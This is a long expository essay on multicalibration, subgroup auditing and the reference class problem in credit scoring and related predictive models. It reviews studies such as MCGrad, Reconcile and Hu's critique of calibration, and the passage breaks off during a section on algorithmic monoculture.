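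In a dataset on consumer credit, researchers found 825 accounts whose holders had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had been late by 30–59, 60–89 and at least 90 days on separate occasions. The model predicted that 90% of these holders would become delinquent within two years, but only 79% did. The group made up 1.7% of the dataset, so a guarantee that covers only groups making up at least 5% would leave it out.

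A lender would probably refuse these people at either figure. But they accounted for 470 of the 496 customers whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and only 286 of them would have remained there after a correction. The error would matter if a company reserved its harshest treatment for the customers ranked riskiest.

Kearns and colleagues object that searching all possible subgroups risks finding patterns that exist only in the sample, and that the method has no formal guarantee that its results will hold for new people. The simulations partly address this objection because they repeat the whole search. Zhang and Neill also checked significant subgroups on held-back data and found that the errors were in the same direction but smaller. A lender should therefore confirm a result on new loans before deciding how large a correction to make.

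*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) extended the scan to more definitions of fairness. The extended scan searches within a protected class, such as women, for a subgroup that the model treats differently from comparable people outside the class. This helps in discrimination cases, but an auditor has to name the protected class first, so the original scan is more useful for ad hoc groups.

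### Auditing many groups at once

A scan returns the group with the strongest evidence of error, but an auditor may also want to know how bad the error could be for the other groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) shows how to calculate limits on the error that hold for every group in a collection at the same time. The auditor needs only the model's predictions and the actual outcomes for people whose data the developers did not use in training.

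The method draws many new samples from these records, with replacement. In each sample, it finds the largest difference across all groups between a group's new error estimate and its original one, after adjusting for group size. A margin that covers this largest difference in 95% of the samples gives limits that hold for all groups at once about 95% of the time. The collection of groups can be infinite, as long as its VC dimension is finite.

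This guarantee becomes exact only as the number of records grows. In one simulation, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 84% of the time with 100 records and 88% with 1,600. Small groups also get very loose limits. The auditor chooses a share of the records, such as 1%, below which the margin grows much faster as a group shrinks. With the settings that Cherian and Candès recommend, a group with 0.25% of the records gets a margin 16 times as wide as one with 1%, whereas the usual formula for a single group would make it about twice as wide.

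They offer a less strict procedure for flagging groups for which a model performs badly. It limits the average share of false alarms to a chosen figure, such as 10%. They applied it to COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people grouped by race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

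These groups came from a short list of attributes, but the auditor can also find groups without one. Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the records to grow a decision tree that predicts where the model goes wrong, and treating each branch as a group. The auditor then tests those groups on the other half. This could find an ad hoc group and describe it by a few features, if the group is large enough and the features are in the data.

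*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to the population a model's training data came from, rather than to the finished model. This can show whether a disparity existed before anyone built the model.

Both scans and audits need outcomes for the kind of people the model might misjudge. A lender has no outcomes for the kind of people it refuses, unless it lends to some of them anyway or has records from before it introduced its cut-off.

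## What experiments and deployed systems show

Researchers usually test multicalibration on public datasets that record an outcome for everyone, whereas a lender does not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Algorithms designed for multicalibration often do little better than ordinary training for groups that researchers list in advance. The gains can be much larger for groups that nobody has listed, but few studies measure them.

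### When ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five contain records such as census answers and mortgage applications, and four contain images or text. For each dataset, they listed 10 to 20 overlapping groups that a company might want to protect, such as Black women or married people over 60. Their main measure was the *worst-group error*, the largest calibration error among the listed groups.

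They compared ordinary training with two kinds of correction. One was a multicalibration algorithm, either the original by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues or a newer one from 2023. The other was standard recalibration, which ignores groups. *Isotonic regression*, for example, replaces each score with one that fits past outcomes better, but never reverses the order of two scores. On a dataset about Americans' medical visits, the worst-group errors were:

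| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

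Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the neural network, the random forest or logistic regression. Training a flexible model to minimise prediction error can remove many group errors by itself, because correcting the scores of people who share a feature makes the model's predictions more accurate. The other models started with larger errors, so they had more room to improve. The original algorithm reached 0.104 whichever model it started from, probably because its best setting used all the data for corrections and left none for training the model.

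The exception was mortgage applications, where the algorithms reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. But getting that error as low as possible for the neural network required holding back 40% of the training data for the corrections, which reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

The algorithms did better on images and text. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classified images of lymph node tissue. But on a dataset of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reached 0.032 without using group information.

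Isotonic regression can help a group only if the model makes roughly the same mistake about everyone, because people with the same old score get the same new one. In the lender's example, it would leave everyone's score at 0.20, which is right overall but far too high for the night-shift workers.

Hansen and colleagues tested only groups with more than 0.5% of the records. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024) tested up to 81 overlapping demographic groups at once, up to 55 of which each made up less than 0.25% of the population. They predicted income or employment from census data for ten US states over four years, a total of 80 tasks.

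Because holding back data for corrections leaves even fewer members of small groups to train on, researchers tried *Mixup*, which trains a neural network on artificial examples, each blending the data of two real people. Mixup improved on ordinary training, especially for small groups, and adding a multicalibration algorithm helped further. Fair Mixup, a version designed to treat groups more equally, made accuracy and calibration worse in nearly every experiment.

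Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* that ordinary training often isn't enough. Their method adds many small decision trees to a finished predictor, and each tree can split people by their score and by membership in a listed group. In predictions of whether someone earned more than $50,000, the method reduced the worst-group error across about 50 groups from 0.282 to 0.087.

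However, this task started from a simple linear model, so the result does not show that a good neural network would need correcting. A second linear model, designed only for multiaccuracy, the weaker guarantee about each group's average score, reached 0.094. The difference between 0.094 and 0.087 is well within the variation between runs.

In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) ask whether multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They trace part of the difficulty to the way most algorithms sort scores into intervals at every step. Narrow intervals contain too few people, while wide ones make the scores coarse.

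### A method that takes features instead of groups

Researchers had listed all the groups in these experiments. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a method that needs no list. They developed it at Meta, where they found that many engineers struggled to say which groups to protect. An engineer using MCGrad only has to choose features, such as age and country, whereas the original algorithm requires her to define groups such as "adults in the US".

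MCGrad works in rounds:

1. It adds each person's current score to their features.
2. It trains a series of small decision trees on past outcomes. Each tree corrects errors that remain after the previous ones.
3. It multiplies the result by a constant close to 1, which reduces the number of rounds it needs.
4. It repeats these steps with the new scores, as long as predictions on separate data keep improving.

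Because the score is one of the features, a tree can find a slice such as "works nights and has a score above 0.15" without anyone defining it. As in the original algorithm, one correction can introduce errors elsewhere, so it often takes several rounds. On six of 11 public datasets, stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error.

If even the first round makes predictions on the separate data worse, MCGrad leaves the original predictor unchanged. This is a sensible precaution, because a predictor can have a fairly low worst-group error and still be of little use. In the medical dataset that Hansen and colleagues used, about 17% of people have the predicted outcome, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The original multicalibration algorithm was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

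Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain mathematically when this approach works. If the corrections can depend only on people's features, the result is multiaccurate. If each correction can also be limited to a range of scores, the result is multicalibrated after a single rounding step at the end. Even without repeated rounding, a method that can learn more detailed corrections needs more data to learn them reliably.

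MCGrad also limits how small a group can be. With its default settings, each branch of a tree must contain at least 160 training records. In addition, the sum of

score × (1 − score)

over those records must be at least 20. At a score of 0.20, 125 records would meet this second condition, but at 0.01 it takes about 2,020. If the outcome is rare, a tree therefore cannot make a separate correction for a group of 1,000 people.

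Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured multicalibration error for the groups that Hansen and colleagues had listed and for a very large set of groups that a computer generated by combining features. The table shows the average reduction in this error, with Jin and colleagues' method labeled "small trees."

| Method | What it is given | Listed groups | Generated groups |
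|--|--|--|--|
| MCGrad | Features | 54% | 56.1% |
| Small trees | Listed groups | 51% | 11.9% |
| Original algorithm | Listed groups | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | Scores only | 16% | 9.6% |

The two methods that received a list of groups reduced the error substantially for those groups, but much less for the generated groups. This is probably the most direct evidence that protecting listed groups does little for the others. The original algorithm could in principle have handled a much larger class of groups, but only slowly. With 1,000 groups, it took about 5,000 microseconds to score a person, compared with about 20 for MCGrad.

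The results varied widely between datasets. For the generated groups, MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on an employment task with 3.2 million records, but only by 4% on a credit dataset with 30,000 records, so a small lender should not expect the average reduction. The error fell by 2.8% on the medical dataset, which showed little evidence of miscalibration to begin with.

### What Meta's results measure

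Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models already in use, Tax and colleagues compared it with *Platt scaling*, a standard recalibration method that fits a simple curve to a model's scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the models, and Meta then switched those 24 to MCGrad.

One measure in these tests was how well a model's highest scores pick out the cases in which the outcome occurs. This measure improved by 1.4% to 33.4% for the four models with detailed results. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so MCGrad must have learned something from the features that the original models had not. The original models also consisted of decision trees, so some of the gain may come simply from training more trees.

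On another Meta platform, MCGrad improved overall calibration for 86% of 120 models, but the calibration error rose by 7.6% or more for at least a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined some of the worst cases and found that most involved mistakes by engineers, such as testing a model on a different population than the one it was trained on.

These results are good evidence of better business metrics but much weaker evidence that Meta's models treat any group of people better, because each figure covers everyone a model scores. The lender's original predictor, for example, was perfectly calibrated overall but overstated night-shift workers' risk by 12 percentage points. Better overall predictions must come from better predictions about some cases, but the production figures do not show which people those cases involve.

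Small groups may also gain less than large ones. MCGrad's stopping rule uses the average prediction error across all users. Correcting scores for a group with 0.1% of users barely changes that average, so random variation could stop MCGrad before it makes the correction. Meta could check this by measuring group errors in its live models, as Tax and colleagues did with public data.

### Why the worst group is hard to measure

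Suppose a predictor gives everyone a 0.20 probability of default, and this is exactly right for each person. If an auditor divides 10,000 people into 1,000 groups of ten, about six groups will by chance have at least six defaults instead of the expected two. The worst-group error would then be at least 0.40, even though every predicted probability is correct.

This is why *Measuring multi-calibration* divides each group's error by the amount that chance would produce in a group of that size, which gives small groups less weight. To measure the error, it sorts the group's members by score, finds the range of scores over which the differences between outcomes and scores add up to the largest total, positive or negative, and divides that total by the size of the group. For a group with equal numbers of people at three scores, and errors of +0.03, −0.06 and +0.03, the largest total comes from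 the middle score alone, and the result is 0.02.

Smoothing the scores avoids the need to choose fixed intervals, which can change the conclusion. For the decision tree in the medical dataset, Hansen and colleagues found that the newer algorithm reduced the worst-group error from 0.261 to 0.156 when they used ten fixed intervals. When they smoothed the scores instead, the error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155, a difference that could be due to chance.

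*Measuring multi-calibration* also generates its own groups. It picks a feature at random, splits its values in the middle, keeps the people on one side, and repeats this until too few remain. The paper used up to 1,000 groups with at least ten members each to test a model that predicted which Californian households had a tablet computer:

| Error measured | Before isotonic regression | After isotonic regression |
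|--|--|--|
| Whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Worst group, adjusted for chance | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Worst group, not adjusted | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Recalibration seems to make the worst group's scores less accurate without the adjustment, but with it, the error falls by more than two thirds. After recalibration, the error for the whole population is no larger than a perfect predictor would show by chance. Even with the adjustment, the worst group's error is nearly four times that amount, though some of the excess comes from picking the worst of so many groups.

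In a similar test with households in Orange County, the worst remaining group was one that nobody would have thought to list. Its definition combined the language people spoke, the sexes of the householders, two survey weights, and whether statisticians had filled in a missing answer about having a telephone. The group is ad hoc and hard to interpret, but the test concerned tablet computers, where a misjudgement does little harm.

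Measures that give large groups more weight can make a correction look unnecessary. When Jin and colleagues predicted people's travel time to work, the uncorrected model already had a low multicalibration error by a measure that weights groups by size. Their method still reduced the worst group's error, unweighted by size, from 0.072 to 0.032.

### When outcomes are only partly known

Sometimes an organisation does not know what happened to each person. A lender may have a sample of people who defaulted and a large file of applicants whose outcomes it does not know. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that it can still estimate a group's error if it knows the overall default rate. For group members with a particular score, the estimated error is

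(overall default rate × share of known defaulters who are such members) − (sum of these members' scores ÷ number of applicants).

Suppose 20% of 1,000 applicants would default, and 4% of the known defaulters work nights. The first part is then 0.20 × 0.04, or 0.008. The 100 night-shift workers each have a score of 0.20, so the second part is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 0.020. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.012, which matches the true error, since 10% of applicants have scores that are 0.12 too high.

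The estimate depends on the accuracy of the overall default rate. If the lender wrongly believed that 30% of applicants would default, the result would be −0.008 and would miss a third of the error. The known defaulters must also be a representative sample of everyone who would default, so the method does not solve the problem of refused applicants.

Futami and Ishida tested this approach on four tabular datasets with six kinds of model, using a fixed collection of groups. The estimates mostly agreed with those based on complete outcomes. They also agreed when the researchers had no individual outcomes, only two sets of records with known, different outcome rates.

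Estimates were less reliable when the data contained only people with the outcome, along with an estimated probability for each. Those probabilities came from another model, whose errors probably carried over into the estimates.

Incomplete outcomes were often good enough for correcting scores too, and the corrections did not greatly reduce accuracy in tests on images and text. Models trained on incomplete outcomes tended to start with larger errors, so correction could improve them more. As in earlier work, corrections based on complete outcomes did not always help, partly because many of those models were already well calibrated.

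### Patients and prompts

Medicine is an obvious use for multicalibration, because doctors often act on a risk score when it passes a threshold. Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that calibration differed by race in systems that select patients for extra care. Such differences can give patients unequal access to treatment.

Noam Barda and colleagues were among the first to apply multicalibration to medical predictions. In 2020 they used it for a model of the risk of dying from COVID-19, when data on individual patients were not available. Halevy and colleagues describe this as transferring corrections learned on one set of data to new predictions. In 2021 Barda and colleagues improved calibration in subpopulations to reduce bias in medical risk models. Hansen and colleagues count this study among the few earlier ones on practical problems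 with multicalibration, but note that such work used small models or only one or two datasets.

The same difference between a score and the true rate can matter more when the risk is low. If a patient's risk is 4% and the model predicts 2%, it has missed half the risk, while predicting 38% instead of 40% makes little difference. William La Cava and colleagues therefore proposed *proportional* multicalibration for predicting hospital admissions. *Measuring multi-calibration* explains that this version gives errors more weight at lower scores.

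Some of the largest improvements have been on medical images. Jin and colleagues tested a model that classified skin lesions as ordinary moles or not. The groups were based on the patient's age and gender and the lesion's place on the body. Their method reduced the worst-group error from 0.291 to 0.089. Because the groups came from information supplied with the images, the test did not cover features visible only in the image, such as skin tone.

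Developers of language models want a model's stated confidence in an answer to match how often such answers are correct. In 2024, Gianluca Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to these confidence scores, using groups formed from users' prompts. The standard algorithm tended to fit noise, so they stopped it early and adapted the score intervals to the data.

Forming groups from prompts removes the need to list groups of people, but the guarantee then applies to groups of prompts rather than groups of people. Hansen and colleagues note that Detommaso and colleagues aimed to improve confidence scores overall and did not focus on fairness to protected groups. For example, if a model is overconfident about questions on tenancy law, correcting this would mainly help tenants and landlords. But if it is overconfident only when migrants describe their situation in a second language, groups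 based on prompt topic could miss the error.

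## What a calibrated score says about one person

Ruth, the slow scroller who repaid two earlier loans, belongs to many groups, and a lender could measure the default rate in each. Perhaps 10% of slow scrollers default, but only 3% of people who have repaid two loans and 6% of people her age. All these rates can be correct, but the lender has to give Ruth a single score.

A *reference class* is the group whose frequency someone uses to assign a probability to one person. The difficulty of choosing that group is called the *reference class problem*. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn described it, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named it. Calibration does not remove the problem, because it concerns averages over groups.

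### Groups that give different answers

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a standard example from philosophy. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred, one of the attendees, is a Canadian former Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a typical attendee, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a former Scout.

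Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. But Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout at the rodeo, so that group has no statistics apart from his own case. (The numbers in the example actually give him away. If he had not paid, nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, not ten. With eleven payers in total, the question would be open.)

A lender has the same difficulty. If it compares Ruth only with past borrowers who match her in every respect, it will find none. If it allows some differences, it has to decide which ones, and different choices give different default rates. Roth and Tolbert point out that training a predictor does not avoid this problem, since training amounts to an automatic search for comparison groups.

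Sometimes one reference class is plainly worse than another. The Black historian John Hope Franklin belonged to a club in Washington where most of the attendants were Black and few members were. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have judged him by his clothes instead of his race. In Alfred's case, nobody can point to a better reference class to judge him by.

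### Emily's score of 8

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) argues that a common view of calibrated scores is false. Defenders of calibration often suggest that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" whatever group a person belongs to, so a judge or lender can take it at face value. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture.

In her example, an algorithm gives everyone in eight equally large groups a score of 8, which stands for a risk of 80%:

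| Race | Age | Sex | Actual rate |
|--|--|--|--|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, and for each combination of race and age. It is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women, so the score is calibrated by race and age but not by sex.

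Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her probability is 80% based on her race alone or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, 65% based on her race and sex, and 70% based on all three.

Comparisons between people have the same problem. Jamal, a 35-year-old Black man, also scores 8. His score means the same as Emily's when people are grouped by race or age, but when they are grouped by sex, his risk is 25 percentage points higher than Emily's.

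Hu argues that 70% is not the right answer merely because it uses everything in the table. Having little information may force someone to use a particular group, but does not make that group a good choice. If race, age and sex were the only recorded features, 70% would be Emily's true probability p* in the sense that multicalibration uses, yet we might have to change the estimate again if we learned that she had a disability. Calibration by race could settle what everyone's score means only if no further fact about anyone were relevant to their risk.

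### Whether more groups would help

Multicalibration, which requires approximate calibration in every group of a chosen class, would improve the algorithm. If the class included every combination of race, age and sex, and the tolerance were small, Emily would have to get a score close to 70%. But 70% is also an average. The rate might be 50% for 20-year-old white women who work nights and 90% for those who work days. We would then have to decide again which group to use for Emily, with her work shift as an additional feature.

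Hu therefore concludes that multicalibration makes progress "only insofar as" it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. She accepts that checking more groups may make predictions more accurate, but notes that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every possible group.

By design, multicalibration leaves out groups that nobody could have identified in advance, but Hu's main objection does not depend on those groups. In Emily's case, the missing group is women, a group anyone could have checked.

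Hu also argues that to be sure calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone, we would have to know that the groups we checked include the right reference class for each person. But if we had a method for finding that class, we could look up each person's rate directly and would not need the assurance. This is a good argument against relying on calibration to interpret a finished score, but a weaker one against multicalibration, which is also a way to produce scores. A lender that knew the right classes could include them among the groups it gives the algorithm, which would then calibrate the scores for each one.

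Defenders of calibration could reply that it was only meant to be fair to groups. Hu answers that an algorithm scores individual women, not women as a group, and that a correct average does little for a woman whose own score is wrong. She is partly responding to the philosopher Benjamin Eva, who describes an algorithm that rates drivers. It gives a risk of 5% to some young drivers whose real risk is 3.75% and to some old drivers whose real risk is 2.5%. At another score, the error favours old drivers, so the two errors offset each other. Eva considers the algorithm fair to old drivers overall. He would require fairness only between groups that matter for social, political or historical reasons, such as age groups, and would allow errors within them to cancel out.

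That rule would exclude slow scrollers for much the same reason that a requirement of social salience would. Hu objects that an old driver with a good credit score gains nothing when the algorithm is too generous to old drivers with bad credit scores. Ruth could likewise object that she gains nothing when an algorithm is too generous to other slow scrollers. Hu's focus on individuals therefore gives members of ad hoc groups a stronger complaint than Eva's focus on significant groups does.

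But it does not give them a simple way to prove it. Hu doubts that statistics alone can show that someone was treated badly *because* she belongs to a particular group. If Ruth's score is too high, the same error may show up in the averages for slow scrollers, renters and people with old phones.

*Calibrated* is therefore an incomplete description of a score. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026), which concerns forecasts in changing conditions, recommends always stating which checks a calibration claim covers and under what conditions the frequencies should hold. A lender following this advice would write something like "calibrated by race and by age, for applicants in 2025". Emily could then at least see that nobody had checked the score by sex.

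### Two predictors that disagree

Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle which reference class is right for one person, but they argue that the problem becomes easier when an organisation makes predictions about many people.

Researchers have found that equally accurate predictors often give the same person very different scores, a phenomenon they call *predictive multiplicity*. Two predictors can disagree even when both are multicalibrated on the same groups. If a bank could justify using either one equally well, its choice between them would decide thousands of applications arbitrarily.

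But a large disagreement is also evidence. Suppose one predictor gives a large group an average risk of 10% and another gives it 3%. The bank cannot observe anyone's individual probability, but it can count the defaults in the group, and the two averages cannot both be right. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn this observation into a procedure called Reconcile:

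1. Find everyone whose two predictions differ by more than a chosen amount *d*. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share *s* of the population.
2. Divide them into people for whom one predictor gives the higher risk and people for whom the other does.
3. In each of these groups, compare each predictor's average with the actual rate. Choose the error for which the group's share of the population times the squared error is largest.
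4. Shift that predictor's scores for everyone in that group by the size of the error, then start again.

Suppose a lender has two predictors, one that relies heavily on how people scroll and another that relies heavily on whether they have repaid earlier loans. The lender also has records of 100,000 past loans that it did not use to build either predictor. It sets both *d* and *s* at 0.05.

| Borrowers | Number | Scrolling predictor | Repayment predictor | Actual default rate |
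|--|--|--|--|--|
| Slow scrollers with earlier loans | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Fast scrollers without earlier loans | 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Everyone else | 85,000 | Within 0.05 of the other | Within 0.05 of the other | |

The largest error is the scrolling predictor's overestimate for slow scrollers, at 0.10 × 0.06², or 0.00036. The lender subtracts 0.06 from that predictor's scores for the group, which lowers them to 0.04 and reduces the predictor's mean squared error by that amount. The two predictors now differ by only 0.01 for these borrowers.

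They still disagree about the fast scrollers. Here too the scrolling predictor has the larger error, so the lender raises its scores from 0.06 to 0.12. The remaining gap is 0.03, and the procedure stops. (The full version also rounds each correction slightly.)

A lender using the scrolling predictor with a cut-off of 8% would have refused Ruth before and would now accept her. It would also start refusing fast scrollers without earlier loans, although 88% of them would repay. Like a scan or an audit, the procedure works only for people whose outcomes the lender knows.

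The procedure found "slow scrollers with earlier loans" through the predictors' disagreement, so nobody had to name the group in advance or even include it in a class of groups. This makes the procedure a useful addition to multicalibration, but it finds only groups on which two predictors disagree. If neither predictor uses working hours, both may give night-shift workers a 20% risk when only 8% default, and the procedure will miss the error.

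### Why the predictors must come together

The argument that the procedure ends is short. As long as it continues, people whose predictions differ by more than *d* make up at least a share *s* of the population, so one of the two groups in step 2 contains at least *s*/2. The predictors' averages for that group are more than *d* apart, so at least one of them is off by *d*/2 or more. Correcting the largest error therefore reduces a predictor's mean squared error by at least

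(*s*/2) × (*d*/2)² = *sd*²/8.

As in the multicalibration algorithm, this limits the number of corrections. Rounding can halve the guaranteed reduction but does not change the argument.

Suppose both predictors start with a mean squared error of at most 0.1, and the lender wants them to agree to within five percentage points for 95% of people. Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are or how many features they use.

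This result seems to conflict with the finding that equally accurate predictors often disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that researchers usually choose the best predictor of a fixed kind, such as a decision tree of limited depth. Reconcile can produce a predictor of a different kind, because it adds rules such as "if the scrolling predictor's score is more than 0.05 above the other's, subtract 0.06". A lender that uses the corrected version has to keep running both predictors and will probably find its decisions harder to explain.

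Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) carried out the first tests of Reconcile in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They built pairs of predictors with similar accuracy that disagreed about at least 5% of people, and ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five datasets covering subjects such as income, credit and crime. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for more than 2,800 on average. In nearly all cases, no disagreement remained.

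However, they counted only differences of more than 0.20 as disagreements. One predictor could put Ruth's risk of default at 2% and another at 20%, and the two would still count as agreeing, although a lender with an 8% cut-off would accept her using the first and refuse her using the second. With a smaller *d*, the procedure would probably need more rounds and more data.

### Whether agreement is enough

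Roth and colleagues state that they guarantee agreement, not truth. They compare two descriptions of the weather. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. No one could tell these descriptions apart using records of past weather. But if a forecaster predicted new days with better than 50% accuracy, anyone who believed the first description would have to give it up.

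They also consider a man called Kasey. Suppose two predictors agree to within one percentage point for 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%. Their agreement about nearly everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues reply that because such people are rare, an organisation can treat them with more care. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is better for them.

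This is a sensible policy, but it protects Kasey only if the organisation adopts it, and the people in his position may have something in common. For any group, the two predictors' average scores can differ by up to

*s* / (the group's share of the population) + *d*.

With both *s* and *d* at 0.01, this limit is 0.11 for night-shift workers who make up 10% of applicants. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the limit is more than 1 and so has no effect. The remaining disagreements could all fall on one small ad hoc group.

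Behzad and colleagues prove that if one predictor is accurate for a minority, reconciling a second, less accurate predictor with it limits the second predictor's error for that minority. But the proof requires the minority to make up at least √(4*d* + 3*s*) of the population. That is 97% with the values in their experiments, and 26% even if *d* and *s* are both 0.01.

The score that predictors agree on can also depend on an arbitrary choice. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled several predictors one after another, the order affected the result. On an income dataset, one order led to a mean squared error of 0.146 and another to 0.155. Some people's final scores must therefore have differed because of the order, which had nothing to do with them.

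Roth and colleagues also propose a method that may help people whom all the existing predictors misjudge. An organisation could keep a set of records for testing complaints, and let anyone challenge its predictor by describing a group. If the group is large enough and its average score is clearly wrong, the organisation corrects the score. By adding random noise to the tests, it can reuse the same records for a huge number of challenges.

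Anyone who suspected the lender of overestimating slow scrollers' risk could challenge it in this way, even if nobody had thought of that group when the lender built its predictor. But a challenge succeeds only if the group's share of the population times the error exceeds a threshold, which shrinks slowly as the number of records grows. For a group of 10% and an error of 0.06, the lender would need about 4.6 million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ruth could not bring a challenge about herself alone, and to bring one about slow scrollers she would need to know that scrolling mattered.

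Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem matters little in practice when data are plentiful. This seems right for the organisation, which will seldom have to choose between two equally good predictors that lead to very different decisions. Hu, however, asks whether a score is right for the person who receives it, and two predictors can agree on a score that is wrong for that person. If every lender then adopts that score, she also loses the chance that another would have judged her differently.

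### Whether Emily has a probability of her own

It may also be a mistake to look for the right probability for one person. Roth and colleagues take no position on this, and their results hold even if every individual probability is really 0 or 1. Hu does not defend a particular theory of probability either, but her argument uses the idea that each person has a right reference class.

Höltgen (2026) rejects that idea in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. On this view, every probability comes from a *prediction method*, which is a simplified description of a situation and a way to turn that description into a number. The probability is not a property of the event. Even the odds at roulette depend on a method. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land more accurately than the usual odds, and they used it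 successfully in casinos.

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a figure that presumably came from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. The statistician Philip Dawid asked whether she was right to see it as her own risk. Höltgen thinks she was, as long as she understood that it depended on how the doctors had classified her. Other doctors could have classified her differently and reached a different figure.

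Höltgen argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so people should choose a method that is likely to be calibrated on the sets they care about.

Suppose a lender earns €80 on each repaid loan and loses €920 on each default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 8%. It makes 1,000 loans, and the predicted risks add up to 40 defaults. If the predictions are calibrated for these borrowers as a whole, 40 of them will default, and the lender will earn 960 × €80 − 40 × €920, or €40,000. The lender does not need to know which 40 will default, or whether any borrower's score was her "real" probability.

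This explains why probabilities are useful to someone who makes many similar decisions better than it explains why Ruth should accept one. Höltgen acknowledges that it is too much to expect calibration over a handful of grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment. A method's good record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but more caution may be appropriate. Höltgen also suggests that people should justify and assess general policies rather than single decisions.

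The advice to choose the sets one cares about also leaves open who chooses. The lender cares about its total losses, and a score that is right on average for all its borrowers may be enough for that. Ruth would want the score to be right for slow scrollers who have repaid before. If neither group gives her true probability, the lender cannot defend its choice by claiming to have found that probability, and needs another reason for using a group that suits its own purposes.

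Ruth can complain that the lender's own records picked out a group she belonged to, that this group defaulted less often than her score implied, and that the lender ignored the difference by averaging her group with others. She can't complain that her real risk was 2%. The lender can check her group's default rate by counting, without settling what probability is. If the difference depends on something the lender never recorded, such as relatives who would help with a missed payment, it can't check the claim this way.

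## When many systems reject the same people

If one lender overestimates the risk of lending to slow scrollers, Ruth loses little if another accepts her the same afternoon. She is much worse off if every lender buys its scores from the same company. Slow scrollers would then face the same overestimate wherever they applied for credit, and an ad hoc group could become a systematically disadvantaged one.

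In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms, often from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from the hiring-software company HireVue in May 2023. Rival suppliers can also produce similar algorithms if they train them on the same data or adapt the same general-purpose model.

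### Ten lenders and a thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten lenders, and every lender refuses 200 of them. The 2,000 refusals could be spread across the applicants in very different ways. If the lenders decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse a given person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they use the same program and the same cut-off, they all refuse the same 200 people. In an intermediate case, they might all refuse the same 100 people, while each picks its other 100 independently from the remaining 900.

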